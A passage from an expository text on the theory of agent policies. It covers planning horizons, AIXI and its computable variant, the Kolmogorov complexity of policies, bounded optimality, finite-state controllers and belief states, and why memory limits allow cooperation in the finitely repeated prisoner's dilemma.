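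With two steps left, the robot should fetch the mail, because delivering it earns 1 point for certain, whereas trying for the coffee earns 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points on average. With three steps left, the mail is worth 2 points, but the coffee is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 3 = 2.43, because the robot has time for two attempts. The robot should therefore fetch the coffee first, and this remains true for all longer horizons.

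The best policy for a finite horizon generally depends on the number of steps left. With an infinite horizon, the remaining future is equally long at every step, so the best policy can be simpler. Boutilier and colleagues cite Ronald Howard's 1960 result that an agent that sees the complete state and discounts future rewards has a best policy that depends only on the state.

When two players plan backwards from the last step, its effect can spread to every earlier step. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

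Suppose the two players play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, both defect because there is no later round in which to punish them. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned if both had cooperated throughout.

The conclusion depends on both players knowing when the game ends and expecting each other to reason this way. Against a fixed program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's latest move, the best policy for ten rounds is to cooperate for nine and defect in the last, which earns 32 points. Cooperation can also last when the ending is uncertain. If another round always follows with probability at least one half, and both players cooperate until somebody defects and defect ever after, neither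 can gain by changing policy.

### Choosing the horizon

Hutter regards the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and then maximises expected reward. If we know how long the agent will run, that is the correct horizon. Usually we don't, partly because how long we are willing to run an agent depends on how well it performs.

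One response to the arbitrary choice of horizon is to discount future rewards. Boutilier and colleagues explain that discounting suits a process with a fixed chance of ending at each step, such as the operation of a robot that may break down. A discount factor of γ = 0.95 corresponds to a 5% chance of ending at each step and an expected lifetime of 20 steps. Hutter objects that the discount factor only replaces one arbitrary timescale with another. In the stopping problem, for example, an agent with γ = 0.95 should stop at step 5, and one with γ = 0.999 at step 32.

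Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have lived. This avoids a fixed timescale, but he is uneasy about building in such a limit from the start. He prefers to weight the reward at step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k. This weighting makes the agent extremely farsighted, but no program can compute K(k) for every k.

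Removing the time limit can lead to absurd results. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row, and receives a reward only on holidays. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first, so an agent with an infinite lifetime works forever and receives nothing. It would have done far better by repeatedly working for two days and resting for four.

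Maximising the average reward per step doesn't solve the problem either. No finite stretch of time affects an average over infinitely many steps, so an agent could waste its first million steps without lowering its score. Hutter leaves open whether the horizon matters much in practice if it is very long and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) steps.

Another option is a moving horizon. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) plans m steps ahead, takes one action, and then plans m steps ahead again. Because the horizon moves forward with each action, the agent never reaches a last step at which it would ignore the future.

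An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may keep putting off what it plans to do. For example, if stopping later always pays more and there is no time limit, an agent that considers five steps at a time first plans to stop at step 5. At step 2 it can see as far as step 6, which pays more, so it changes its plan. It keeps postponing and never stops. An agent with a constant discount factor does not change its plan in this way, because the relative weight of any two future steps stays the same as they approach.

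Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. With two actions and two possible observations, a full search covers about a million futures for m = 10 and about a trillion for m = 20. Veness and colleagues therefore have their agent sample futures, concentrating on the actions that have done best so far while still trying the others. The agent can act whenever its time runs out, and its estimates improve the longer it searches.

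## Which policies can a short, fast program compute?

Backward induction produces a table of choices, and an agent needs a program to carry them out. Every policy with a finite horizon has such a program, because we can store the table in it. Most policies have no program much shorter than the table, and some of the short programs would take far too long to run.

### A program for every policy

We can save space by storing only the actions. List the histories in a fixed order, with shorter ones first and those of equal length in numerical order. For the copying task with T = 3, the order is the empty history, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11. A policy is then a string of seven digits, and the program only has to work out which digit to return. This version starts with 0 and then copies the latest flip:

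```
actions = "0010101"

def act(history):
    position = 2**len(history) - 1 + int("0" + history, 2)
    return int(actions[position])
```

If the coin lands on 1 and then 0, the position is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. The digit at position 5, counting from zero, is 0, which matches the latest flip. Changing the string can produce any of the other 127 policies, and a longer string covers a longer horizon.

Each entry takes one bit when there are two actions, and log₂|A| bits in general if we pack the entries efficiently. The whole program therefore takes about N log₂|A| + c bits, where c is the length of the fixed part. The string for the copying task with T = 10 has 1,023 bits. One agent in the tiger problem with T = 4 has three actions and 15 histories, so its string fits in 24 bits.

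### Most policies have no short program

A policy's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that returns the policy's action at every history up to the horizon. A simple count shows that most policies have a complexity close to or above N log₂|A|.

A program is a string of bits. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so 1 + 2 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 strings are shorter than k bits. For a given horizon, each string computes at most one policy, so fewer than 2^k policies have a program shorter than k bits. The table applies this to the copying task with T = 10, which has 2^1023 policies.

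| Length of program | Number of such programs | Share of policies they can compute |
|---|---|---|
| under 1,023 bits | 2^1023 − 1 | all but one, at most |
| under 1,013 bits | 2^1013 − 1 | fewer than 1 in 1,024 |
| under 923 bits | 2^923 − 1 | fewer than 1 in 2^100, or about 10^30 |

Even if every short string were a program and no two programs computed the same policy, policies would need programs more than 1,021 bits long on average. A table filled in by tossing a coin for each entry would almost certainly have no program much shorter than the table itself.

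For longer horizons, most policies are too large for any physical computer to store. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* cites an estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits. The number of histories in the copying task exceeds that figure at T = 399. A chess table with 10^150 entries far exceeds it, so if the agent chose between two moves at each entry, nothing in the universe could store a typical chess policy in any form.

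By contrast, the copying policy's string of actions is a 0 followed by 01 over and over, a pattern that a program can exploit. A Python program that returns the latest observation, or 0 before the first flip, takes 92 characters, or 736 bits at eight bits per character. Programs of that length or less can compute fewer than one in 10^86 of the policies for T = 10. The same program works for every horizon, including T = 20, where the table has 1,048,575 entries.

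Policies close to the one that copies the flip also have short programs. A policy that differs from it at one history needs about 10 more bits, enough to pick out one of the 1,023 histories for T = 10. Listing more than a hundred exceptions this way would take more bits than the table. Policies that use only the step number and the latest flip are also easy to describe. There are 2^19 of them for T = 10, so each needs at most 19 bits in addition to a fixed program.

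A policy with a short program can still fail. The policy that always gives the opposite of the flip never scores a point, though its program is about as short as the copying policy's. Program length does separate a regular policy from a random table, so it might work as a test for lookup tables.

### The choice of programming language

These lengths depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the one-bit program "0" computes a policy of their choice, but then "0" could not compute any other policy. The choice of language therefore affects which policies have short programs, but the counting argument limits how many do in every language, because it counts only strings of bits.

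Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the standard result on how much the language matters, known as the invariance theorem. It concerns languages based on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other. Let U be a suitable language of this kind, and let V be any other language. There is then a constant c, which depends on V, such that for every object x

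K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This holds because we can write an interpreter for V in U. Any program in V then runs in U with the interpreter placed in front of it, and c is the length of the interpreter.

An interpreter may take thousands of bits, so the theorem is of little use for a policy with three entries, or even 1,023. For T = 30, the table has more than a billion entries, so the interpreter's length hardly matters.

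No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Finding a program that computes an object gives an upper limit on the object's complexity, as the 92-character program does for copying. To show that no shorter program exists, we would have to know what every shorter one does. Some of these may run for a very long time without answering, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop. The counting argument proves that most policies are incompressible, but it doesn't give us a way to identify one.

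### Trading reward against complexity

Stefansson and Johansson use Kolmogorov complexity to plan for an agent in a known, deterministic environment. They look for the sequence of actions that maximises

r₁ + … + r_T − βK(a₁…a_T)

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards and β is the price of each bit. Suppose one plan earns 10 points and needs 40 bits, while another earns 9 points and needs 20 bits. At β = 0.1 the second plan is better, by 7 to 6. At β = 0.01 the first is better, by 9.6 to 8.8. If β is positive but small enough, the formula selects the simplest of the plans with the highest reward.

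Stefansson and Johansson's measure covers only the actions the agent takes from one starting state, not the whole map. In the copying task, the policy has a short program, but its actions follow the coin, so a typical run of a thousand actions has no description much shorter than a thousand bits. This difficulty does not arise in a deterministic environment, and they leave uncertainty for future work.

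Backward induction (dynamic programming) relies on splitting a plan's score into a part for the current action and a part for the rest. Rewards can be split this way, but Stefansson and Johansson prove that Kolmogorov complexity cannot. Suppose the complexity of any string of T binary actions were a sum of separate amounts, one for each action. By the counting argument, some string x has a complexity of at least T. Let y be x with its 0s and 1s swapped. Its complexity is almost the same, because a short program can convert either string into the other.

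At each position, one of the strings x and y has a 0 and the other has a 1. If complexity were a sum of separate amounts, one for the bit at each position, x and y would therefore have the same total complexity as a string of T zeros and a string of T ones. But each of the other two strings needs only about log₂ T bits, enough to write down the number T, plus a constant. For T = 1,000, the total is about 2,000 bits for x and y and about 20 for the other two, apart from constants that do not grow with T, so the totals cannot be equal when T is large.

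Intuitively, how much an action adds to a plan's complexity depends on the actions around it. Another 1 adds little to a long run of 1s but may break the pattern of a run of 0s. We could still use backward induction if we treated each complete sequence of past actions as a separate state. But with two actions, there are 2^T complete sequences, so this would be no better than checking every plan.

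Stefansson and Johansson propose two ways around the problem. The first uses backward induction to find every action that belongs to a plan with the highest reward. It then builds such plans one action at a time, always extending the partial plan with the lowest estimated complexity. In one test, a robot had to cross a room of 60 × 60 positions between opposite corners. A shortest route has 59 moves to the right and 59 moves down, in any order, so there are about 2 × 10^34 shortest routes. After examining about a million partial plans, the search found a simple one that alternated between the two moves.

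They could not compute the true complexity, so they estimated it by dividing a plan into blocks of 12 actions and looking for patterns within and between the blocks. In a 20 × 20 room, the estimate was about 36 for some alternating routes but 92 for the route that goes right to the wall and then straight down, even though that route is just as easy to describe. The plan with the lowest estimate may therefore not be the simplest.

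The second method limits the complexity of each 12-step stage separately, so backward induction works again from one stage to the next. Under the strictest limit, the robot could only repeat one action throughout a stage, and from some starting points it could not reach a goal in the middle of the room. A slightly looser limit let it get there, sometimes by a detour that kept every stage simple but made the whole route more complicated.

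### Programs that must answer in time

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. Hutter points out that tasks such as computing the digits of π often have short, slow programs as well as long, fast ones. In chess, a program that searches every continuation to the end of the game is short, but it would run out of time on its first move.

Russell and Subramanian include time in their definition of what an agent can do. Their machine M runs the agent's program for one step at a time, and each step has room for only a finite number of instructions. They call an agent function feasible if some program produces it on M:

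Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}

Feasibility is stricter than computability, which requires only that a program eventually produce the right answer. A full chess search eventually finds the best move in any position, but it does not compute the map that scores best under tournament rules, because its clock runs out before it finishes searching.

A machine's memory also limits the number of feasible maps. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes (2^26 bits) of program memory. It can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. The number of possible chess tables has about 3 × 10^149 digits, so the computer could produce only a tiny fraction of them.

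For a designer who assigns probabilities to a set of environments **E**, a perfectly rational agent has the map with the highest expected value. There may be no program that produces this map on the machine in question. Russell and Subramanian therefore choose among programs instead of maps:

l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, **E**), among all programs M can run

They call an agent with such a program bounded-optimal. At least one always exists, since the machine can hold only finitely many programs.

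Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with an idea they find in I. J. Good's 1971 work, under which the agent chooses the best computation to carry out before each decision. That choice also takes time, and it may be harder than the decision itself. Under bounded optimality, the designer makes this choice in advance by choosing the program. The definition does not explain how to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian expect this to be difficult for large classes of programs, but they solve the problem for one small class.

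### The mail sorter

Their example is a machine that scans the postcode on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several rules for reading postcodes, each with a running time and a quality, which is the probability that the rule gives the right answer. A program is a sequence of these rules. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine uses the answer from the highest-quality rule it has completed.

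Suppose one rule takes 1 second and is right 50% of the time, and another takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. If the next letter always arrives after exactly 5 seconds, the slow rule alone is best. Running the quick rule first would leave too little time for the slow one.

Now suppose that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The quick rule finishes 90% of the time and the slow rule finishes 50% of the time, so either one alone sorts 45% of the letters correctly. If the machine runs the quick rule and then the slow one, it completes both 40% of the time and only the quick one 50% of the time. It then sorts 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 61% of the letters correctly.

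Russell and Subramanian prove that a single rule is enough when the deadline is known, or when every second of delay has a fixed cost. For an uncertain deadline, they find the best sequence of rules by dynamic programming, in time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. The machine could also learn its rules from experience. If each learned rule is within ε of the best possible rule with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program is within ε + 2δ of the best.

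They simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks, whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence performed about 7% better than the single network, without extra hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular. These figures depend on the assumed accuracy formula, because the simulation didn't use real networks.

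### Allowing for a faster machine

A small change to the machine may change which program is best, so Russell and Subramanian define a looser standard, modelled on the way complexity theorists ignore constant factors in running time. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant k, it performs at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison uses each program's worst result among environments of the same complexity and applies only above some level of complexity.

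This looser standard lets one program handle many deadlines. It contains the best programs for deadlines of 1 unit of time, 2 units, 4 units, 8 units and so on, and runs them in that order. When a signal marks the real deadline, the program stops and uses the best answer it has.

Suppose a rival program answers at time s. One of the deadlines in the list is at least s but less than 2s, so the part for that deadline gives an answer at least as good. The earlier parts together are allowed less time than this one, so the combined program finishes it before time 4s. On a machine four times as fast, it would have the answer before time s. If the parts are only asymptotically optimal, the machine has to be faster still.

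### Searching all the short programs

Hutter's AIXI cannot run on any computer, because its average over all computable environments is uncomputable. Hutter also describes a version that can run, AIXItl, which considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps to choose an action.

1. Before the agent starts, generate every string of P bits. Check whether each string is a proof, in some fixed logical system, that a particular program never overestimates its future reward. Keep the programs that have such a proof, and discard any that are longer than l bits.
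2. Give each remaining program the history of actions and observations, and run it for up to t computing steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward that would follow if it were in control from then on. If it takes too long, count its estimate as zero.
3. Carry out the action that comes with the highest estimate. Receive the next observation and return to stage 2.

Without the proofs, a program could always win by attaching an enormous estimate to a useless action. Hutter allows the estimate to be too low but never higher than the true value, which is the program's expected reward under AIXI's own average over environments. This must hold at every history, including those in which other programs chose the earlier actions.

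Each action takes on the order of t·2^l steps, because there are about 2^l programs to run. If l is 100, t is a million and every program qualifies, a computer that carries out 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The search for proofs takes on the order of P²·2^P steps, which is usually far more, because a proof about a program has to be longer than the program. Hutter accepts that a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy problems.

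Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program that stays within the limits l and t and has a proof of at most P bits. At every history, the estimate AIXItl acts on is at least as high as the estimate from any such program. The theorem compares these estimates, not the rewards the programs would earn. Suppose one program would earn 9 points but estimates 2, while another would earn 3 and estimates 3. AIXItl follows the second program because its estimate is higher.

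Hutter acknowledges this weakness and notes that some programs may choose good actions quickly but need far too long to justify them with a high estimate. Others may never overestimate their reward but have no proof of this, or none short enough. A good program may also be unable to take over halfway through another program's strategy, just as a chess player may struggle to continue someone else's game.

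AIXItl takes much longer than t steps per action, so the theorem does not show that it is bounded-optimal on a machine that allows only t. AIXItl is closer to the asymptotic standard, with a speed-up factor of about 2^l. Russell and Subramanian say they would be content with an asymptotically optimal program unless the factor were enormous, as it is here.

Hutter first considers limiting the programs that describe the environment instead of those that control the agent. The agent would then have to search every possible future, taking on the order of (|A||O|)^h · 2^l · t steps to look h steps ahead. It would be sure to do well only compared with other agents that plan by exhaustive search. Hutter considers this of no practical interest, because a chess program that searches exhaustively in a reasonable time plays very badly.

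### Agents with finite memory

Hibbard avoids uncomputability by using only finite machines. His agent acts at discrete steps up to some large T, with finite sets of actions and observations. It models its environment with programs that can make random choices but have limited memory. One can always work out whether such a program will halt. In the simplest case, without random choices, a program with b bits of memory can be in at most 2^b states. If it is still running after 2^b steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever.

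After each observation, the agent selects the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in the history h, given the agent's actions, and |q| is the length of q in bits. Suppose a program for a fair coin has 20 bits and one for a coin that always lands on 1 has 22. After two flips of 1 the programs are tied, because the fair coin had a one in four chance of producing them. After a third flip of 1, the agent prefers the second program. The agent then uses the chosen program to predict the future, and selects actions by backward induction with discounted utility.

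If the environment has a limited size, there are only finitely many possible environments, policies and agent programs. Hibbard concludes that an agent could in principle answer any question about them by checking every case. This avoids the undecidable questions that arise in logical theories that include ordinary arithmetic. The calculations are still impractical, because the resources needed to find the best model grow exponentially with the length of the history. Hibbard considers inaccurate models and limited memory and speed to be the more serious problems.

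These limits make it hard for an agent to judge whether it would benefit from a better computer. To find out directly, it would have to do calculations that only the better computer could finish in time. Hibbard proposes that the agent record the discounted utility that followed each of its past actions and treat these values as additional observations. The agent then uses its model of the environment to predict a value for each possible next action, without searching further ahead. If increases in computing power have tended to bring higher utility, the agent can learn this from the record. Hibbard compares this to chess, where Ferreira (2013) found an approximate relation between a program's search depth and its rating, so one can predict how well an improved program will play before building it.

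## How much memory does a policy need?

A program can be short and still need a lot of memory. Suppose an agent answers each flip with whichever side of the coin has come up more often so far, or with 0 if they are tied. The program takes only a few lines, but it has to keep a count that can grow for as long as the agent runs. Program length doesn't measure how much memory a program needs, so we need a model of an agent in which memory is explicit.

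### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller, which game theorists call a finite automaton, has four parts. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, writes them as ⟨M, q₁, f, g⟩:

- M is a finite set of memory states.
- q₁ is the state in which the controller starts.
- f : M → A gives the action for each state.
- g : M × O → M gives the next state, based on the current state and the latest observation.

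At step 1 the controller takes the action f(q₁). If it then observes o, it moves to the state g(q₁, o), takes the action for that state, and so on. The controller's size is the number of states in M.

This controller starts with 0 and then copies the latest flip:

| State | Action | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (start) | 0 | X | Y |
| Y | 1 | X | Y |

This controller works for any horizon. Starting it in Y gives the policy that begins with 1 and then copies. No one-state controller can do this task, because it would always take the same action. The short program for copying in the first section stored nothing between steps, but it received the latest flip as an input when it chose its action. A controller chooses its action from its state alone, so its state has to record the flip.

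Recording which of n states the controller is in takes log₂ n bits, so copying needs one bit of memory. The rules f and g don't change while the controller runs, and they count as part of its program.

### Counting controllers

With n labelled states and a fixed starting state, there are |A|^n ways to choose the actions. The transition rule has n|O| entries, each with n possible values. The number of controllers is therefore

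|A|^n · n^(n|O|)

With two states, two actions and two observations, there are 4 ways to assign actions to states and 16 ways to choose the transitions, which gives 4 × 16 = 64 controllers. Many of them compute the same policy. In 32 controllers, both states have the same action, so the transitions don't affect behaviour. In another 8, the actions differ but the controller never leaves its starting state. These 40 controllers compute only two policies, "always 0" and "always 1". Each of the other 24 computes a different policy, so the 64 controllers produce 26 policies in all.

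With three states, duplicates also arise because swapping the labels of the two non-starting states changes the table but not the behaviour. There are 5,832 three-state controllers for the same actions and observations, and they compute 1,054 distinct policies.

### The smallest controller for a policy

Any policy with horizon T has a controller with at most N states. We use one state for each observation history and give it the action the policy prescribes there. Each new observation moves the controller to the state for the current history with that observation appended. The transitions from the longest histories can go anywhere, because the agent has already taken its last action.

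Without a time limit, some policies have no finite controller. One example is the policy of answering with the side that has come up more often, or with 0 if the sides are tied. Suppose 1 is ahead by five flips in one history and by six in another. After five more 0s, the agent must answer 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It therefore needs a different state for each lead, and the lead can grow without limit.

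In general, the smallest controller for a policy has one state for each distinct continuation, where the continuation after a history is what the policy prescribes from that history onwards. Two histories with different continuations must lead to different states, because a controller always behaves the same way from a given state. The controller therefore needs at least as many states as there are distinct continuations. It needs no more than that, because the continuations themselves can serve as the states. Each one specifies an action to take now, and each observation turns it into another continuation.

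Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, measure a strategy's complexity by this number and show that it equals the size of the smallest automaton. They count continuations after every possible history, including those in which the player departs from its own strategy. Neyman's version leaves out histories with such departures, which matches the policies here.

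The count can be smaller than it first appears. Three states are enough for the learning agent from the first section, which answers 0 until it has seen two 1s and copies from then on. The agent can be in four situations: no 1s yet, one 1, copying after a 0, and copying after a 1. The second and third can share a state because they have the same continuation. In both, the agent answers 0 to every 0 and 1 to the next 1, and copies after that.

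### What a time limit saves

A finite horizon complicates the rule, because continuations after longer histories are shorter. With T = 10, the copying policy has one continuation that covers ten actions, two that cover nine, two that cover eight, and so on, for a total of 19. Two states are still enough, because the controller can keep copying after the last step.

Two histories can share a state if their continuations agree for as long as both last. We can find the smallest controller by going through the histories from shortest to longest. A history gets a new state only if its continuation disagrees with the continuation of every history that got one earlier. The histories that get new states therefore all disagree with one another, so no smaller controller could work.

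Suppose T = 3, and the agent answers 0 twice and then repeats the first flip.

| History | Actions from here on | State |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0, then 0, then the first flip | new state X |
| 0 | 0, then 0 | shares X |
| 1 | 0, then 1 | new state Y |
| 00 and 01 | 0 | shares X |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | new state Z |

The finished controller replaces the seven histories with three states. It stays in X after a 0, moves from X to Y after a 1, and always moves from Y to Z. It would go wrong at a fourth step, but the task ends after three.

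The saving can be large even for irregular policies. In the copying task with T = 10, N is 1,023, but 255 states are enough for any policy. These are one state for each of the 127 histories at which the agent takes its first seven actions, and one for each of the 128 possible policies for the remaining three. After each of the last three actions, the controller moves to any of the 128 states that gives the right actions for the steps still left.

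Most policies can't do much better. There are about 2^1009 controllers with 75 states, so they can compute fewer than one in 10,000 of the 2^1023 policies. But the agent that answers with the more frequent side needs only ten states for T = 10, because it can stop counting once one side is too far ahead for the other to catch up in time to affect an answer.

### Belief states

The size of the smallest controller measures how much memory a given policy needs. A designer who has not yet chosen a policy may instead want to know what is worth remembering from the history. If the designer knows how the environment works, the agent only needs to remember its belief state, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the environment's hidden states.

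The agent can update its belief b without storing the history. If it takes action a and observes o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) P(s′, o | s, a) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over the old states s, and the denominator is the total probability of observing o, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the tiger problem with one agent, a sound from the right cancels an earlier one from the left. While the agent only listens, its belief therefore depends on how many more sounds have come from the left than from the right. After nine sounds there are 512 possible histories but only ten possible beliefs.

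*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions under which a summary of the history can replace the history itself. Sinha and Mahajan call such a summary an information state.

1. The summary and the current action determine the expected reward. Knowing the rest of the history would not change it.
2. The summary and the current action determine the probabilities of the next summary.

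If both conditions hold, backward induction can use summaries instead of histories, and the resulting policy is as good as any that uses the full history. Sinha and Mahajan state this for an infinite horizon with discounting. With a finite horizon, the agent may also need to know the step number. The belief state meets both conditions in every such problem, and in some problems a simpler summary does too. A record of only the last few observations usually fails, because earlier parts of the history may still affect what the agent should expect.

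A belief state is enough to achieve the best possible reward, but not to carry out every policy. Suppose an agent's policy is to open the left door only if the first sound it heard came from the right. After nine sounds, it can't follow this policy using its belief alone, because the belief doesn't record the order of the sounds.

Sinha and Mahajan point out that keeping the belief up to date can take a lot of computation, and that an agent can't compute it without knowing the probabilities in the formula. There may also be infinitely many possible beliefs, and then no finite controller can keep track of them exactly. In the tiger problem, each further sound from the same side produces a belief the agent has not held before.

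### Agents with a fixed amount of memory

Another approach is to fix the agent's memory first and look for the best policy that fits. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, call an agent bounded if four things describe it: a finite set of agent states, a starting state, a rule that gives action probabilities for each state, and an update rule

u : S × A × O → S

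This is a finite-state controller that can choose its actions at random and also uses its latest action when it updates its state. The update is deterministic, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that random updates would allow more behaviours.

The agent state includes everything about the agent that can change, such as the weights of a neural network, so learning is a series of moves between states. Abel and colleagues say that the definition covers every agent built so far, and give as examples DQN and MuZero, two systems that learned to play games. Such agents have an enormous number of states, because a machine with k bits of memory has 2^k of them.

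Abel and colleagues say an agent has finished learning, or converged, when the number of states in the smallest controller that produces its future behaviour can no longer fall. In a run of the three-state learner above, that number falls from three to two at the first 1 and stays at two. By this measure the agent has converged before it begins to copy, because nothing it sees afterwards changes the rule it is following.

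Limiting the memory greatly reduces the number of candidates. Aditya Mahajan's notes, *Designer's Approach*, consider an agent that sees only the current observation and remembers nothing else. The rule for each step stays the same size however long the agent has been running, so the number of policies is exponential in T instead of doubly exponential. The same is true of an agent with n memory states whose rules may change from step to step. It has at most

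(|A|^n)^T · (n^(n|O|))^(T−1)

sets of rules. For two states in the copying task with T = 10, that is 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16, compared with about 9 × 10^307 policies. If the same rules must apply at every step, there are only 64, whatever the horizon.

The search is smaller, but ordinary backward induction no longer works, because it relies on the agent remembering its history. Mahajan's notes describe a method that goes back to Witsenhausen. The designer plans before the agent starts and tracks the joint distribution of the environment's state and the agent's memory. This distribution depends only on the rules chosen so far, so the designer can use backward induction on it to choose one rule for each step.

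Forgetful agents also lose two guarantees that hold for agents with full recall. One is that, with an infinite horizon and discounting, the best rule need not change with time once the agent has a suitable summary of its history. In an example from Sinha and Mahajan, an agent moves along cells numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The right action is 0 in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and 1 everywhere else. The right action earns a point and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one loses a point and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only which of two colours its cell has. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule based on colour earns about 4 points. A rule that changes with the step number can always give the right action and earns 10, but it needs a clock, which is a kind of memory.

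Limiting memory can also break the guarantee that some deterministic policy is among the best. Suppose an agent with one memory state acts twice, gets the same observation both times, and succeeds if its two actions differ. Any deterministic policy repeats its action and fails, whereas tossing a coin each time to choose between two actions succeeds half the time.

### When two controllers count as the same

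Different controllers can compute the same policy, so we need to define when two of them are equivalent. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* uses a strict test for deterministic agents. Two agents with the same set of memory states are behaviourally equivalent if, in every deterministic environment and from every starting memory state and environment state, one step of interaction gives both the same new memory state, new environment state and reward.

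Agents in this definition, like those of Abel and colleagues, use their own actions to update their memory. An agent's update rule therefore has entries for actions the agent would never take in a given state, and the test ignores these entries. With two memory states, two actions and two observations, there are 4 × 2^8 = 1,024 agents. Grouping agents that differ only in unused entries gives 64 classes of 16. There are also 64 two-state controllers, because a controller's update rule has no entries for actions the controller doesn't take.

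The 64 classes still compute only 26 policies. The test compares memory states one by one, so it treats two controllers as different if their states have different labels, or if they differ only in a state that neither reaches from the start. An observer who could see only the actions would need the coarser comparison, in which two controllers are the same if they compute the same map.

The paper uses its test to link agents to process functions, which come from the study of causality in physics. A process function for one agent maps a memory state and an observation to a new memory state and an action. The environment turns that action into the observation, which closes a loop, and the definition requires that the loop always have exactly one consistent solution. If the action could depend on the observation that follows it, an agent could always choose the action that matches its next observation.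 In an environment that returns the agent's action as its observation, both 0 and 1 would then be consistent. The action must therefore depend on memory alone, and the paper proves that each class of equivalent agents corresponds to exactly one process function.

### Too small to count the rounds

A limit on memory can change how players treat each other. When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated a known number of times, the backward induction argument for always defecting depends on each player being able to plan to defect in a particular round, which requires counting the rounds.

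The payoffs are as before: 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects. The observation is the opponent's latest action. The grim trigger is a two-state controller that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. Against it, a player who cooperates for all ten rounds earns 30 points. The only way to earn more is to defect in round 10 alone, which earns 32. Defecting for the first time in round 9 earns at most 30, and in round 8 at most 28.

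A controller needs ten states to cooperate nine times, observing the same thing every time, and then defect. If it returned to an earlier state during those nine rounds, it would repeat the same cooperative loop and never defect. So if both players must use controllers with two to nine states, two grim triggers are in equilibrium. Both cooperate throughout, and neither player can gain by switching to another controller.

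The choice of punishment matters. If 0 means cooperate and 1 means defect, the copying controller also cooperates with itself, but it answers each defection with only one of its own. An opponent with only five states can repeat a cycle of four cooperations and one defection, so its second defection falls in round 10. Over the ten rounds it earns 12 + 5 + 0 + 9 + 5 = 31 points, one more than by cooperating throughout.

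Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that cooperation is possible under much looser limits. Let m₁ and m₂ be the largest numbers of states allowed to the two players. For every positive integer k there is a number T₀ such that, if T ≥ T₀ and

T^(1/k) ≤ min(m₁, m₂) ≤ max(m₁, m₂) ≤ T^k

then the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies in which the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff for cooperating. With k = 3 and T = 1,000, for example, the limits could be anywhere from ten states to a billion, provided that 1,000 rounds are enough for the theorem to apply. Its statement does not say how large T₀ is.

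A controller with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, so the argument about grim triggers no longer explains why the players cooperate. Roughly, the equilibrium requires each player to follow a long pattern of moves chosen at random, which takes up so many states that too few are left for counting the rounds.

The limits cannot grow too quickly, however. A player in this game faces 2^T − 1 observation histories, so a controller with that many states can carry out any deterministic strategy, and the players are back in the unrestricted game, where they always defect. Neyman's later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that only one player's limit has to grow more slowly than exponentially, as long as both limits are at least as large as the number of rounds. In long games, the equilibria then come close to every jointly achievable combination of average payoffs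 that gives each player at least the 1 point it could secure by defecting.

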